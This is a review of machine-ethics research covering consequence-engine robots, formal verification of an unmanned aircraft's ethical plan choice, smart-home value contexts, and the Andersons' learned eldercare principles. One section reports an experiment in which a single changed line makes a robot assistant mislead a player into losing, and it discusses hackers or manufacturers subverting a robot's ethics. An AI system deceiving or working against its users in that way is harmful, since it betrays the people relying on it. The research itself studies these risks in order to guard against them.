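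Asimov's second law requires a robot to obey humans unless this conflicts with the first law, and his third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. Vanderelst and Winfield tested these priorities by running the same code in four experiments. With no order and nobody else at risk, the robot avoided the dangerous table, but it went there when ordered to. It left its route to block a human walking towards danger. When it had an order to go elsewhere, it still blocked the human first and then carried out the order.

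To avoid needless switching, the robot enforced a new choice only if the best option led the next best by at least 0.2. Read literally, this rule also fails when two rescues score equally well from the start, because neither leads by 0.2 and the robot continues its original errand. The four experiments could not reveal this problem because each had only one human.

### Turning the helper into an opponent

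Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used the same kind of robot in a version of the shell game, where a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two marked spots on the floor served as the cups. Only the robot assistant had the right answer. It could do nothing, walk to either spot, or point to either one. In its simulation, the player went wherever the assistant pointed.

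The program scored the player and the assistant with the same formula as before, except that *d* was now the distance from the wrong spot. It then combined these scores into a single value for each action. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that combined them.

| Version | Value of an action | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The player's score | Pointed to the right spot if the player was heading for the wrong one |
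| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the right spot itself, whatever the player wanted |
| Aggressive | Minus the player's score | Pointed to the wrong spot if the player was heading for the right one |

A player who ends on the wrong spot scores about 0.08, and one who ends a metre away from it scores almost 1. The ethical version prefers the action with the higher score. The minus sign changes the scores to about −0.08 and almost −1, so the assistant prefers the action that makes the player lose.

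Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that a robot able to help people necessarily has the means to harm them. A manufacturer might secretly program a robot to exploit its users, which they compare to Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions. Users or technicians might choose harmful settings if the ethics are adjustable. Their greatest worry is that hackers could change the ethics of a whole fleet of driverless cars. Encryption would help, and so would making each robot verify its rules with a secure server and run without explicit ethics if the check fails. But they doubt that these measures would stop a determined attacker. Someone might also be able to switch the ethics off just by blocking the connection to the server.

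They say these risks "raise serious doubts" about building ethical decisions into safety-critical robots. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield wrote that he had thought two years earlier that the benefits outweighed the risks, but was no longer sure. In 2025 he reported that no ethical robots were in real-world use and that none seemed likely to be for some years. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues are more favourable in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, finding good initial reasons to pursue ethical machines and treating the risks as something to manage.

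One reply to Vanderelst and Winfield is that leaving out the ethics would not remove the danger. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will go to avoid them, and an attacker could misuse those predictions whether or not the car has a moral rule. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that ordinary cars can be hacked too, but argue that a robot with explicit ethics is easier to turn into a weapon because its behaviour depends on a few rules. That was certainly true of their own robot. But when the moral part of a program is one line long, it is also easy for an inspector to find, check and lock. The experiment showed how little an attacker with full access would need to change, but did not test how hard it would be to get that access.

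### What the engine leaves out

The designers had programmed the hole's correct location into robot A's simulation, so A could not have responded if they had moved the hole. A motion-tracking system supplied the positions of the other robots. The experiments therefore tested how A acted when it had nearly perfect information about the present but imperfect predictions of the next ten seconds.

Those ten seconds also covered only one action at a time. Dennis and colleagues, who rebuilt the engine to verify it formally, point out that such an engine can't detect when an action will leave only unethical options. For instance, a robot might block one person's path and then be unable to help the next.

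The models of people were even simpler. H drove straight ahead and reliably turned away from obstacles, and the simulated human in the NAO experiments stopped whenever the robot came within half a metre. A real person might step round the robot, or might have already seen the hole. Vanderelst and Winfield say that the model of the human may be the hardest part to build, but they argue that it need only be as complex as the robot and its job require. That may work for a robot with one narrow task. Prediction becomes harder when the other party is also predicting. In Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment*, two robots with consequence engines walked towards each other. They usually passed normally, but in 10–20% of trials they got caught in a "dance", as people sometimes do in a corridor.

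The score measures only physical danger and leaves out the probabilities that risk scores for self-driving cars include. It has no penalty for obstructing someone, so the robot would block a firefighter who was walking into danger on purpose. Dennis and colleagues note that their version treats an outcome as equally bad in every context, which is too simple for a home robot that has to weigh a person's privacy against the need to report a problem. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, quoted by Robohub, fairly judged that the original robot's makers could claim that it takes one kind of moral consideration into account, but not that it can choose the right action all things considered.

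### Separate measures and a black box

A single score is also hard to explain, because it doesn't show which consideration determined the choice. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues therefore kept the measures separate in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. Their simulation outputs, among other things, how close the human and the robot would each come to danger and how close the robot would get to its objective. A BDI-style program, which reasons with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, then compares the options using rules ranked in the order of Asimov's laws.

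The new design also plans rescues only when they are needed. The e-puck had to evaluate a grid of destinations in every cycle, which is practical only in a small arena. In the new design, the engine first simulates the ordinary controller's candidate tasks. If all of them would let the human get too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the human.

Two more rules help the robot choose among interception points that are equally good under Asimov's laws. While the human is still far from danger, the robot prefers the point where it would wait longest for the human to arrive, which leaves room for errors in the predicted path and timing. Once the human is close to danger, the robot prefers the point with the shortest walk, because a humanoid may fall on the way. The earlier engines made no comparable allowance for wrong predictions.

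The design also includes an "ethical black box", a recorder modelled on aircraft flight recorders. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that it should store the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning, so that investigators can find out why the robot made a wrong decision. The e-puck team had to work out the cause of the dithering from videos, but a record of the scores in each cycle would have shown it directly. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) proposes a draft open standard for these recorders.

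A log of this kind records only the robot's internal model of events, so investigators need other evidence too. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident in which a volunteer wore a powered frame on the upper body. Other volunteers then interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, and used their accounts and the black box data to establish what had happened and how to prevent a recurrence.

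## Proving that an unmanned aircraft makes ethical choices

Unlike an ethical black box, which helps investigators find a wrong decision after a machine has made it, formal verification is used to look for wrong decisions before the machine goes into service. It involves proving mathematically that the machine's program has a stated property. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) proved that a program that controls an unmanned aircraft in emergencies always carries out the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs".

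The purpose was to provide evidence for certification, the process by which a regulator accepts an aircraft as safe. An earlier conference paper by the same four researchers, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013), points out that people assume a human pilot won't use the aircraft to commit murder, and will break the rules of the air (aviation's traffic regulations) if a life depends on it. Nobody can assume this of a program, but engineers can at least inspect it, which they can't do with a pilot's mind.

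### How a BDI agent decides

The aircraft's software has two layers. The lower layer handles continuous tasks such as following a route, and regulators already know this kind of software from ordinary aircraft. The upper layer is a BDI agent, which makes high-level decisions using beliefs, desires and intentions. Desires are the agent's long-term aims, and intentions are the aims it is actively pursuing.

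A programmer also gives the agent a library of plans, each with a trigger, a guard and a body. The new goal "avoid a collision" is the trigger for one of the aircraft's plans. The guard requires the agent to believe that it is in the avoidance phase of flight and has no route yet. If it holds both beliefs, the agent carries out the body by requesting a route to the right, following it and waiting to see whether the danger has passed.

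These built-in plans follow the rules of the air, and the researchers treat them as ethical by default. Ethical reasoning starts only when no built-in plan applies, or when the agent has tried one and it failed. The agent then requests new plans from a separate route planner, which returns each plan with a list of the ethical principles it might break. The researchers wrote the planner's output by hand for each test rather than building a general planner.

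### Principles ranked by gravity

An ethical policy is a set of principles together with a ranking of how bad it is to break each one. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, restate the definitions from the 2016 article. They write Eφ for a principle, meaning that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. A policy is then a pair ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩, where 𝔼 is a finite set of such principles and ≥ puts all of them in order, possibly with ties. The aircraft's general policy has four principles:

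do not damage property > do not damage the aircraft itself > do not harm animals > do not harm people

The sign may look reversed, because the principle on the left is the one that is less bad to break.

Such general principles mean different things in different situations. For example, moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but not when it is in the air. The agent therefore has a list of concrete principles for each phase of flight. Each principle is ranked with a whole number, and a higher number means that violating the principle is worse.

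The agent compares two plans by the gravest principle each would break, and prefers the plan whose gravest violation has the lower rank. If the ranks are equal, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that rank. If those numbers are also equal, it compares the plans at the next rank down. The agent may therefore break a principle when every alternative is worse, whereas Arkin's governor would block an attack that broke any prohibition.

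### An emergency landing

In one test the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land. The planner returns three plans:

| Landing site | Principles at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4); objects on the ground (3); 500-foot low-flying rule (2); own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5); 500-foot low-flying rule (2) |
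| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4); 500-foot low-flying rule (2) |

Landing in the field with people comes last because it has the gravest violation, at rank 5. The other two plans each have one violation at rank 4. Of these, only landing in the field with power lines also has a violation at rank 3, so the agent lands on the road.

Adding up the ranks would give the same answer here, since the totals are 10 for the field with power lines, 7 for the field with people and 6 for the road. But if the road were blocked, an agent that used totals would choose the field with people. An agent that followed the researchers' rule would choose the field with power lines, because under that rule no number of lesser violations can outweigh a graver one.

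The rule Dennis and colleagues use is easy to state and check, but it is crude. It considers only whether a plan risks breaking a principle and ignores how likely or severe the harm is. If one walker at the far edge of a large field is enough for the planner to list "people", the aircraft will risk hitting a power line instead, even if the line supplies a hospital. The designers could add a principle for that case, but they would have to anticipate it.

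The researchers based their scenarios on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In another scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. If it continues straight on, it may hit a manned aircraft (rank 4). If it turns right, it may hit a member of the airport staff (3) and damage itself (1). The agent turns left, where the aircraft may hit the runway lights (2) and damage itself (1).

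### Checking every path

A test runs a program in some of the situations it may encounter, while model checking covers every state the program can reach. If the stated property fails in any of those states, the checker returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that led to the failure.

Model checkers commonly work on a simplified description of the system, which may differ from the real program. The checker in this project, AJPF, instead runs the agent's own code on a modified Java virtual machine and explores all possible executions. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends BDI agents partly for this reason, and notes that the checking is done off-line, so it does not slow the agent in operation.

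The 2013 proof concerned an encounter with another aircraft. The unmanned aircraft is cruising when an intruder approaches head-on. The rules of the air require a right turn, but the intruder is still approaching after the turn. With no built-in plan left, the agent turns to the planner, which offers three more:

| Plan | Principles at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
| Turn left | φ₁: the turn-right rule (2) |
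| Emergency landing | φ₂: the 500-foot rule (2); φ₃: do not hit objects on the ground (3); φ₄: do not hit aircraft (4) |
| Return to base | φ₄: do not hit aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left, and the intruder matches the turn. Both remaining plans risk hitting an aircraft, but the emergency landing also risks hitting something on the ground, so the agent chooses to return to base and succeeds.

That is only one way the encounter could go. For the proof, the researchers let the intruder appear or disappear at any point and let each plan either succeed or fail. They then proved four properties, one for each principle. The property for φ₃ is:

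□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

The symbol □ means "always", B means "the agent believes", and the arrow means "if … then". The formula means that whenever the agent believes its chosen plan risks hitting objects on the ground, it also believes that every plan it has not yet tried risks hitting either objects on the ground or an aircraft. For each property, the checker explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

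The four properties show that the agent never accepts a violation while it has an untried plan whose violations are all less serious. They do not cover ties. An agent that chose the emergency landing over the return to base would still satisfy all four, because both plans violate φ₄. Dennis and colleagues add that further properties of the same form can show that the agent always chooses the most ethical option.

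The 2016 work also used model checking to test whether the ranking itself gives sensible results. Dennis and Fisher describe an aircraft with up to four landing sites: the three in the table above and an empty field. The checker went through every combination of available sites, 15 if at least one is always available. It confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft lands on a public road only when there is no empty field.

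### Beliefs inside the proof

Every statement in the proved property is about what the agent believes. Suppose the planner overlooks some walkers in a field and reports that landing there puts no ethical principles at risk. The agent lands among them, and the property still holds because the agent chose the best plan on its list.

Limiting the proof to the agent's decisions makes sense, because engineers know exactly which part it covers and can test the sensors and the planner by other methods. But a regulator would need both the proof and the test results. In this case, the researchers made most of the moral judgments themselves when they wrote the lists of principles at risk. A real planner would have to produce such lists from sensor data within seconds, and an error in them would affect the choice as much as an error in the ranking.

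### A robot that chooses correctly while a person falls

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied the same method in 2015 to the consequence engine, which simulates each possible action and compares the predicted harm. They rewrote the engine in a form that AJPF could check. For one set of proofs, they ran it without any surroundings. The engine had to choose among four abstract actions, *a*₁ to *a*₄. Each could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the human collides with something, or the robot does. That makes 16 yes-or-no facts and 65,536 combinations, and the checker covered them all. One of the properties they proved, with "falls" short for "the human falls into the hole", is:

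□((B selected(*a*₁) ∧ B outcome(*a*₁, falls)) → (B outcome(*a*₂, falls) ∧ B outcome(*a*₃, falls) ∧ B outcome(*a*₄, falls)))

If the engine selects an action after which it predicts the human will fall, it must predict the same for every alternative. If it selects an action that it predicts will drop the robot into the hole, each alternative must either do the same or make the human fall or collide. These results confirm that the engine prioritizes the human's safety over the robot's, as its designers intended.

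Before these proofs, Dennis and colleagues had placed the engine in a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. They needed a finite grid because the checker can't explore the endless positions of a real arena. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two simulated humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. The researchers proved that if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it will never afterwards believe that the human has fallen in.

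They could not prove that nobody falls. A second program, the probabilistic model checker PRISM, calculated that the first human never falls into the hole but the second falls with a probability of 0.71875. The robot always began by moving to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. When the second human came into danger, the hole lay between that human and the robot, and the robot had no safe path.

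The engine therefore made no wrong choice by its own standard, but a person still fell in about 72% of cases. The robot's first move caused the problem, and the engine rated that move safe because it evaluates only one action at a time. The proof about the four abstract actions could not have revealed this because it included no grid or sequence of moves. Probabilities like PRISM's usefully supplement a proof about choices, although these depend on a very crude grid.

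The team later used the same approach on the humanoid robot that ranks tasks by Asimov's laws. Dennis and Fisher report that the checker supplied two or three tasks and every possible comparison between them under each law (one better, the other better, or both equal). The robot chose a task that broke the third law, which protects the robot itself, only when all the other tasks broke the first or second law.

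### When the context changes

The aircraft agent's design assumes that its designers know every context in advance and that only one context applies at a time. If contexts overlap, the ranking may leave some pairs unranked. For instance, φ₂ may rank above φ₁ in one context and φ₃ above φ₁ in another, while neither context has a ranking between φ₂ and φ₃. The agent then can't decide between a plan that breaks φ₂ and one that breaks φ₃.

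Numbers chosen for one context can also be wrong in another. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* with a house that saves energy by switching off lights. The system gives a value of 1 to having the lights off. It gives poor visibility a value of −10 during the day and the evening, when people need to see, and 0 at night, when they are asleep. It turns a light off if the total would be above zero.

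| Context | Lights off | Effect on visibility | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | None, because there is daylight | 1 | Switch off |
| Evening | 1 | −10 | −9 | Leave on |
| Night | 1 | 0 | 1 | Switch off |

If the house used its night values in the evening, the total would be 1 and the house would leave the family in the dark. If it used its evening values at night, it would keep the lights on until morning.

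The solution is to attach a condition to each set of changes. A context is a pair ⟨φ, *f*⟩, where φ is a guard formula, such as "it is night", and *f* is a function that updates the values. In each cycle the system reads its sensors, works out which guard formulas are true, and applies the matching updates to a default set of values. Any value that isn't updated keeps its default. Because the system starts from the defaults in every cycle, the night values no longer apply when night ends.

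Several guards can be true at once, for example when there is a fire at night, so the designers have to check that contexts which can occur together never give different values to the same thing. This check prevents conflicts between contexts, but the researchers leave resolving them for later work. Guards also depend on the system's beliefs. If the system wrongly believes that it is night, it will correctly apply the night values and turn off the lights during dinner.

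Dennis and colleagues built the method into a program called Juno and tested it on a larger household example. The house can turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate everyone. Playing on the console keeps the children quiet, which helps if a parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents.

A utilitarian version of Juno, which picks the action with the highest total value, turns on the console whether the parent is wrapping presents or wants to watch television. A Kantian version forbids using people merely as a means, so anyone whom the plan uses must also benefit from its goal. It turns on the console when the parent is wrapping presents, because the children will benefit from them, but not when the parent wants to watch television. The Kantian rule can only forbid actions. On a quiet evening it permits both an evacuation and switching on the lights, so the researchers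 let the utilitarian program choose among the actions that the Kantian rule allows.

Both versions have to evacuate the house in a fire, whatever else is going on. The researchers proved this for every possible sequence of contexts:

□(B(fire) → ♦D(evacuate))

The symbol ♦ means "eventually", and D means that the agent has attempted the action. The property therefore requires that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it will eventually try to evacuate the house. It sets no deadline and doesn't require the attempt to succeed. Checking the property is most useful when residents change the settings, for example after their views on screen time change. If a change stops the agent from trying to evacuate the house, the checker returns the situation in which this happens, so nobody has to discover it by trial and error.

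### The smart home that would not evacuate

Some researchers hope to avoid this kind of checking by asking the people affected for their values, writing these down explicitly and having those people approve the written version. Dennis and Fisher reject this approach because of a mistake they made themselves. They had given a Juno house the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad results. Among other conditions, the doctrine forbids using a bad result as the means to a good one.

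The simple model assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because they use electricity, and 10 to people's safety. When a fire broke out after dark, the house had to turn on the lights so that people could see and leave safely. The principle forbade the evacuation because having the lights on was a slightly bad result and also a means to the good one. A utilitarian house would have evacuated people because the two values add up to 9.

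Each line of the model looked reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed the problem. The researchers could not agree on a solution at first. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect of the evacuation and no longer a means to it.

Dennis and Fisher conclude that a machine's ethics needs two kinds of check. The first establishes that the program follows its moral theory, for instance that it always chooses the least bad option. The second establishes that the theory and its values give the right answer in particular situations, such as a fire at night. The house's program would have passed the first kind, because it applied the principle of double effect correctly. The second kind needs situations where people agree on the answer, so it can't settle real moral dilemmas, but it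 can cover the evacuation of a burning house.

### Practical demands

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, compared the main working systems and asked what would still be hard if philosophers agreed about ethics. A machine has to balance several moral considerations at once, often within a fraction of a second. It must be able to propose better actions as well as veto bad ones, and people must be able to understand and verify its reasoning. Methods that optimise many goals at once can balance these considerations, but their results are hard to explain or prove correct.

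A further difficulty is getting the evidence a machine needs to make ethical choices, which Dennis and Fisher find researchers have explored particularly little. A simulator can predict a fall but not whether an action would undermine someone's free will, so the machine sometimes has to ask. They suggest that a home robot could check that a smoker knows the risks and, if so, let them smoke without interfering again.

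Their proposed design has an "ethical arbiter", which decides by explicit rules, and several evidence modules, each responsible for one consideration such as safety or privacy. Engineers could then verify the arbiter separately from the accuracy of the modules. They acknowledge that the design solves none of the problems by itself. It makes the arbiter easier to prove correct but leaves the harder work to the modules, and the aircraft's proof did not cover that work either.

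### How the work grows

The computation needed for exhaustive checking grows quickly, because each additional independent yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations. The consequence engine with four actions had 65,536 combinations. A fifth action would add four more facts and raise the number to 1,048,576. The 2013 aircraft paper leaves open how well its method would scale.

Making a moral choice can take as much computation as checking one. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, studied how the computation grows with the size of the problem. A consequentialist agent choosing the best single action has to evaluate each action once. If it can combine actions, it has to evaluate every combination, and if their order matters, every ordering of every combination.

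| Available actions | Plans if order doesn't matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

These figures assume that the machine can look up the true value of any plan. In practice it has to work out causes and effects from uncertain evidence. A common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probabilities of events depend on each other. Calculating these probabilities in an arbitrary network, even approximately, is NP-hard, which means that no known method is efficient for every network. Using rules doesn't avoid the difficulty, since for one logic of obligation and action no algorithm can always determine whether a set of statements is consistent.

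Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that designers should aim for the best that limited resources allow. That seems right for a machine that must find the best action in an open world. Limited resources are less of a problem for the aircraft agent, which compares three ready-made plans by rank and could easily compare a hundred. Restricting networks to simple structures can also make the probabilities practical to compute, though Stenseke warns that a simple structure may misrepresent the real causes.

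With a small agent, the difficulty is in the planner. A planner with only seconds to work can't examine every route, so it returns a few. The agent picks the most ethical of these, but they may leave out a better landing site. The proof still holds, because it covers only the plans the agent has.

### What no checker can decide

Some problems can't be solved by any general method, however much time is available. The best-known is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose a program A could always decide this correctly. Someone could then write a program B that takes the text of any program and uses A to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. B runs forever if A answers yes and stops if A answers no. Given its own text, B would therefore stop if and only if it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction,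 so A can't exist.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describe a moral problem in which an engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch. A robot guard must release her if the software can never send a trolley onto a track where people are working, and must detain her if it can. The robot may read the whole program, the situation involves no randomness, and one choice is clearly right. Yet no algorithm can make the right choice for every program she might have written, even if she promises that the software always finishes quickly.

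Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs do. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of whether an AI agent stays within its refund limit. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) concludes that the guarantees of program verifiers "can never be total". Fox (2024) disputes part of this reasoning in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, arguing that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being moral, so deciding this is not necessarily impossible.

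The theorem limits tools that must give a correct answer for every possible program, so it doesn't prevent a complete proof about one particular program. The aircraft agent in the intruder scenario had 54 states, and a checker that examines all of them has made a complete check. A regulator can also refuse any software that its makers can't prove safe. The robot guard can't do the same without wronging an innocent engineer, but the regulator would only be requiring the makers to write a simpler program.

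### Newer methods

In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) extend verification to agents that learn by trial and error, without a hand-written library of plans. One of their algorithms checks whether the agent's learned policy gives it the right obligations, and another changes the policy to meet them. They demonstrated both on small grid worlds and on simplified models of neural networks' decisions.

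*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) checks ethical decisions based on risk using Petri nets, which are diagrams in which tokens move between places as a system changes state. Basing decisions on risk addresses a weakness of the aircraft's policy, which treats unlikely and nearly certain dangers alike.

*Formal Raising* (2026) proposes ethical verification throughout an AI's development, using a configurable order of priorities to resolve conflicts and explain the result. It also describes two related projects. Priya and Rao developed a logic for obligations that extend over time and used automated theorem proving to evaluate it on a loan-prediction system and on COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will reoffend. Ghosh and Smith combined deontic logic with formal verification for the unmanned aircraft, in a setting where the context can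 change and several agents act at once.

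## Companion robots that weigh duties or apply moral theories

The aircraft agent's designers ranked its principles by hand for each phase of flight. A companion robot, which keeps an older or ill person company and helps with daily tasks, faces smaller moral conflicts, but faces them all day. It needs more than a fixed ranking, because respect for a patient's wishes may outweigh a small gain in comfort but not the need to prevent serious harm. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wrote GenEth, which learns a principle from cases on which ethicists agree. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, describes a robot that judges each action by several moral theories.

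### Learning a principle from cases

The Andersons started from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which is binding unless another duty overrides it. Ross gave no general rule for deciding which duty takes precedence, and thought that well-educated people could see the answer in each case. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) explains how the program turns such case-by-case verdicts into a rule.

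The ethicist scores each action on each duty with a whole number, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson give the example of a patient who refuses medication. Notifying an overseer scores 1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, and not notifying scores −1 and 1. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (2, −2). If the ethicist judges that notifying is right, the program stores (2, −2) as a positive case and the reverse, (−2, 2), as a negative one.

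The learned principle is a list of clauses, each with a minimum for every difference:

*p*(*a*₁, *a*₂) ← (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,₁ ∧ … ∧ Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙ,₁) ∨ … ∨ (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,ₘ ∧ … ∧ Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙ,ₘ)

Here Δ*d*ᵢ is how much better action *a*₁ does than *a*₂ on duty *i*. Action *a*₁ is ethically preferable if it meets every minimum in at least one clause.

GenEth begins with every minimum at its lowest possible value, so any action counts as preferable to any other. It then raises the minimums until no negative case passes. If that also excludes a positive case, the program adds another clause to cover it. One set of training cases is about whether a car should take control from its driver, with duties to prevent collisions, stay in lane and respect the driver's autonomy. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should not interfere. The difference is (0, 0,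 2), and raising the minimum for autonomy from −2 to −1 excludes its reverse. In the second, the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. The difference is (0, 2, −2). No single clause can admit both cases and exclude their reverses, so the program produces two, (−2, −1, −1) and (−2, 1, −2).

Sometimes two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts. The program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a duty or widen a scale to explain the difference.

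For medication reminders, GenEth learned when notifying the overseer is preferable to not notifying:

Δharm ≥ 1 ∨ Δbenefit ≥ 3 ∨ (Δharm ≥ −1 ∧ Δbenefit ≥ −3 ∧ Δautonomy ≥ −1)

Δharm measures how much better notifying does at *avoiding* harm. If the medicine would only make the patient slightly more comfortable, notifying gains 2 on benefit and loses 2 on autonomy. This satisfies no clause, so the robot accepts the refusal. If the benefit is as large as the scale allows, notifying gains 4, which satisfies the second clause, so the robot notifies. Any net reduction in harm is enough to satisfy the first clause. The Andersons say they proved that fixed weights for each duty can't capture all such relationships.

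### Reminding a patient or recharging

The Andersons first put a principle of this kind into a Nao humanoid. An overseer entered the time for the medicine, the greatest harm and benefit at stake, and how many hours until each would take effect. The robot adjusted its duty values as the hours passed. The Andersons wrote in Scientific American that, to their knowledge, it was the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions. It had only a few options, such as reminding the patient again or accepting the patient's refusal.

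A later version had six actions and seven duties. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports running it in simulation and on a real robot. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how it decides. The robot reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery" and "refused medication". A decision tree, built from examples that the project's ethicist supplied, converts these into duty values for every action. The robot then ranks the actions using the learned principle and carries out the top one.

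The table gives the duty values at two moments, the first from Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, and the second from Liao and colleagues. The numbers represent, in order, honouring commitments, staying ready for work, avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The values for the other two duties, which concern lack of interaction and long immobility, are zero throughout.

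| Action | When reminding comes first | After the patient refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | (−1, 1, 0, −1, 0) | (0, 1, −1, −1, 0) |
| Remind the patient | (1, −1, 0, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, −1, −1, 0) |
| Engage an inactive patient | (−1, −1, 0, −1, 0) | (0, −1, −1, −1, 0) |
| Warn that an overseer will hear of it | (−1, 0, 0, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, −1) |
| Notify the overseer | (−1, 0, 0, −1, −2) | (0, 0, 1, −1, −2) |
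| Look for another task | (−1, −1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, −1, 1, 0) |

At the first moment, subtracting the values for charging from those for reminding gives (2, −2, 0, 0, 0). Under one of the principle's ten clauses, an action is preferable if it is at least 1 better on commitments, at most 3 worse on readiness, at most 2 worse on doing good, and no worse on harm or immobility. Reminding meets all these conditions. Subtracting the other way gives (−2, 2, 0, 0, 0), which satisfies none of the ten clauses, so the robot reminds the patient.

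After the refusal, a further reminder violates the duty to honour commitments, while charging no longer does. Charging now scores 1 higher than reminding on commitments, 2 higher on readiness and the same on everything else, so their order reverses. The full ranking, from best to worst, is warn, notify, look for a task, charge, engage and remind. Warning ranks above notifying because it intrudes less on the patient's autonomy.

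At the first moment, charging, reminding and looking for a task each total −1, as do charging, warning and looking for a task at the second, so adding up the numbers would not settle either choice. The learned clauses break these ties. But the change from one moment to the next comes entirely from the decision tree, so an ethicist who checks only the principle leaves the tree's part in the robot's moral judgment unchecked.

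As Liao and colleagues note, the existing robot treats all its perceptions as facts. If it mishears "I've just taken it" as a refusal, it will warn a patient who has done nothing wrong. They propose a reasoning layer that checks perceptions for conflicts. For example, "low battery" and "fully charged" cannot both be true, and if the robot also knows that the battery is abnormal, it rejects "fully charged". This layer may not catch a misheard sentence, because the sentence may not conflict with any other perception.

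### What five ethicists agreed on

To test the principles, the Andersons compared the program's answers with those of five ethicists on 28 multiple-choice questions. They called this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by comparing its answers with a person's. The questions covered medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), the Andersons report that the ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. They disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment, but a majority agreed with the program on every question.

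The agreement rate is less impressive than it looks, partly because one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, the rate is 95 of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from, so agreement on them confirms the original verdicts but does not show that the principle extends to new cases. The ethicists also judged written dilemmas, so the test did not check whether a robot in a real room would assign the right duty values to its actions.

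A more basic objection is that ethicists may agree and be wrong. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details changed people's intuitions, and argue that professional ethicists are no more reliable. Their evidence on professionals is indirect, since the review they cite compares ethicists' behaviour with their stated beliefs and doesn't test their intuitions. Their argument that a method based on consensus can't help where there is none is stronger. The Andersons reply that machines should not make decisions in such areas, and that people agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. But a care robot can't always abstain, because doing nothing when a patient refuses medicine is also a choice.

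Hooker and Kim also object to assigning a number to autonomy. Suppose a company could please 10,000 shareholders by falsely testifying against one manager. If each shareholder's benefit counts as 1, they argue, the violation of the manager's autonomy would have to count as −10,001 to rule this out, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This is a good argument against a system that adds up its scores, but the Andersons' principle doesn't add them up, and it could include a clause that forbids severe violations of autonomy however large the benefit. GenEth would learn such a clause only if the ethicists supplied cases that required it.

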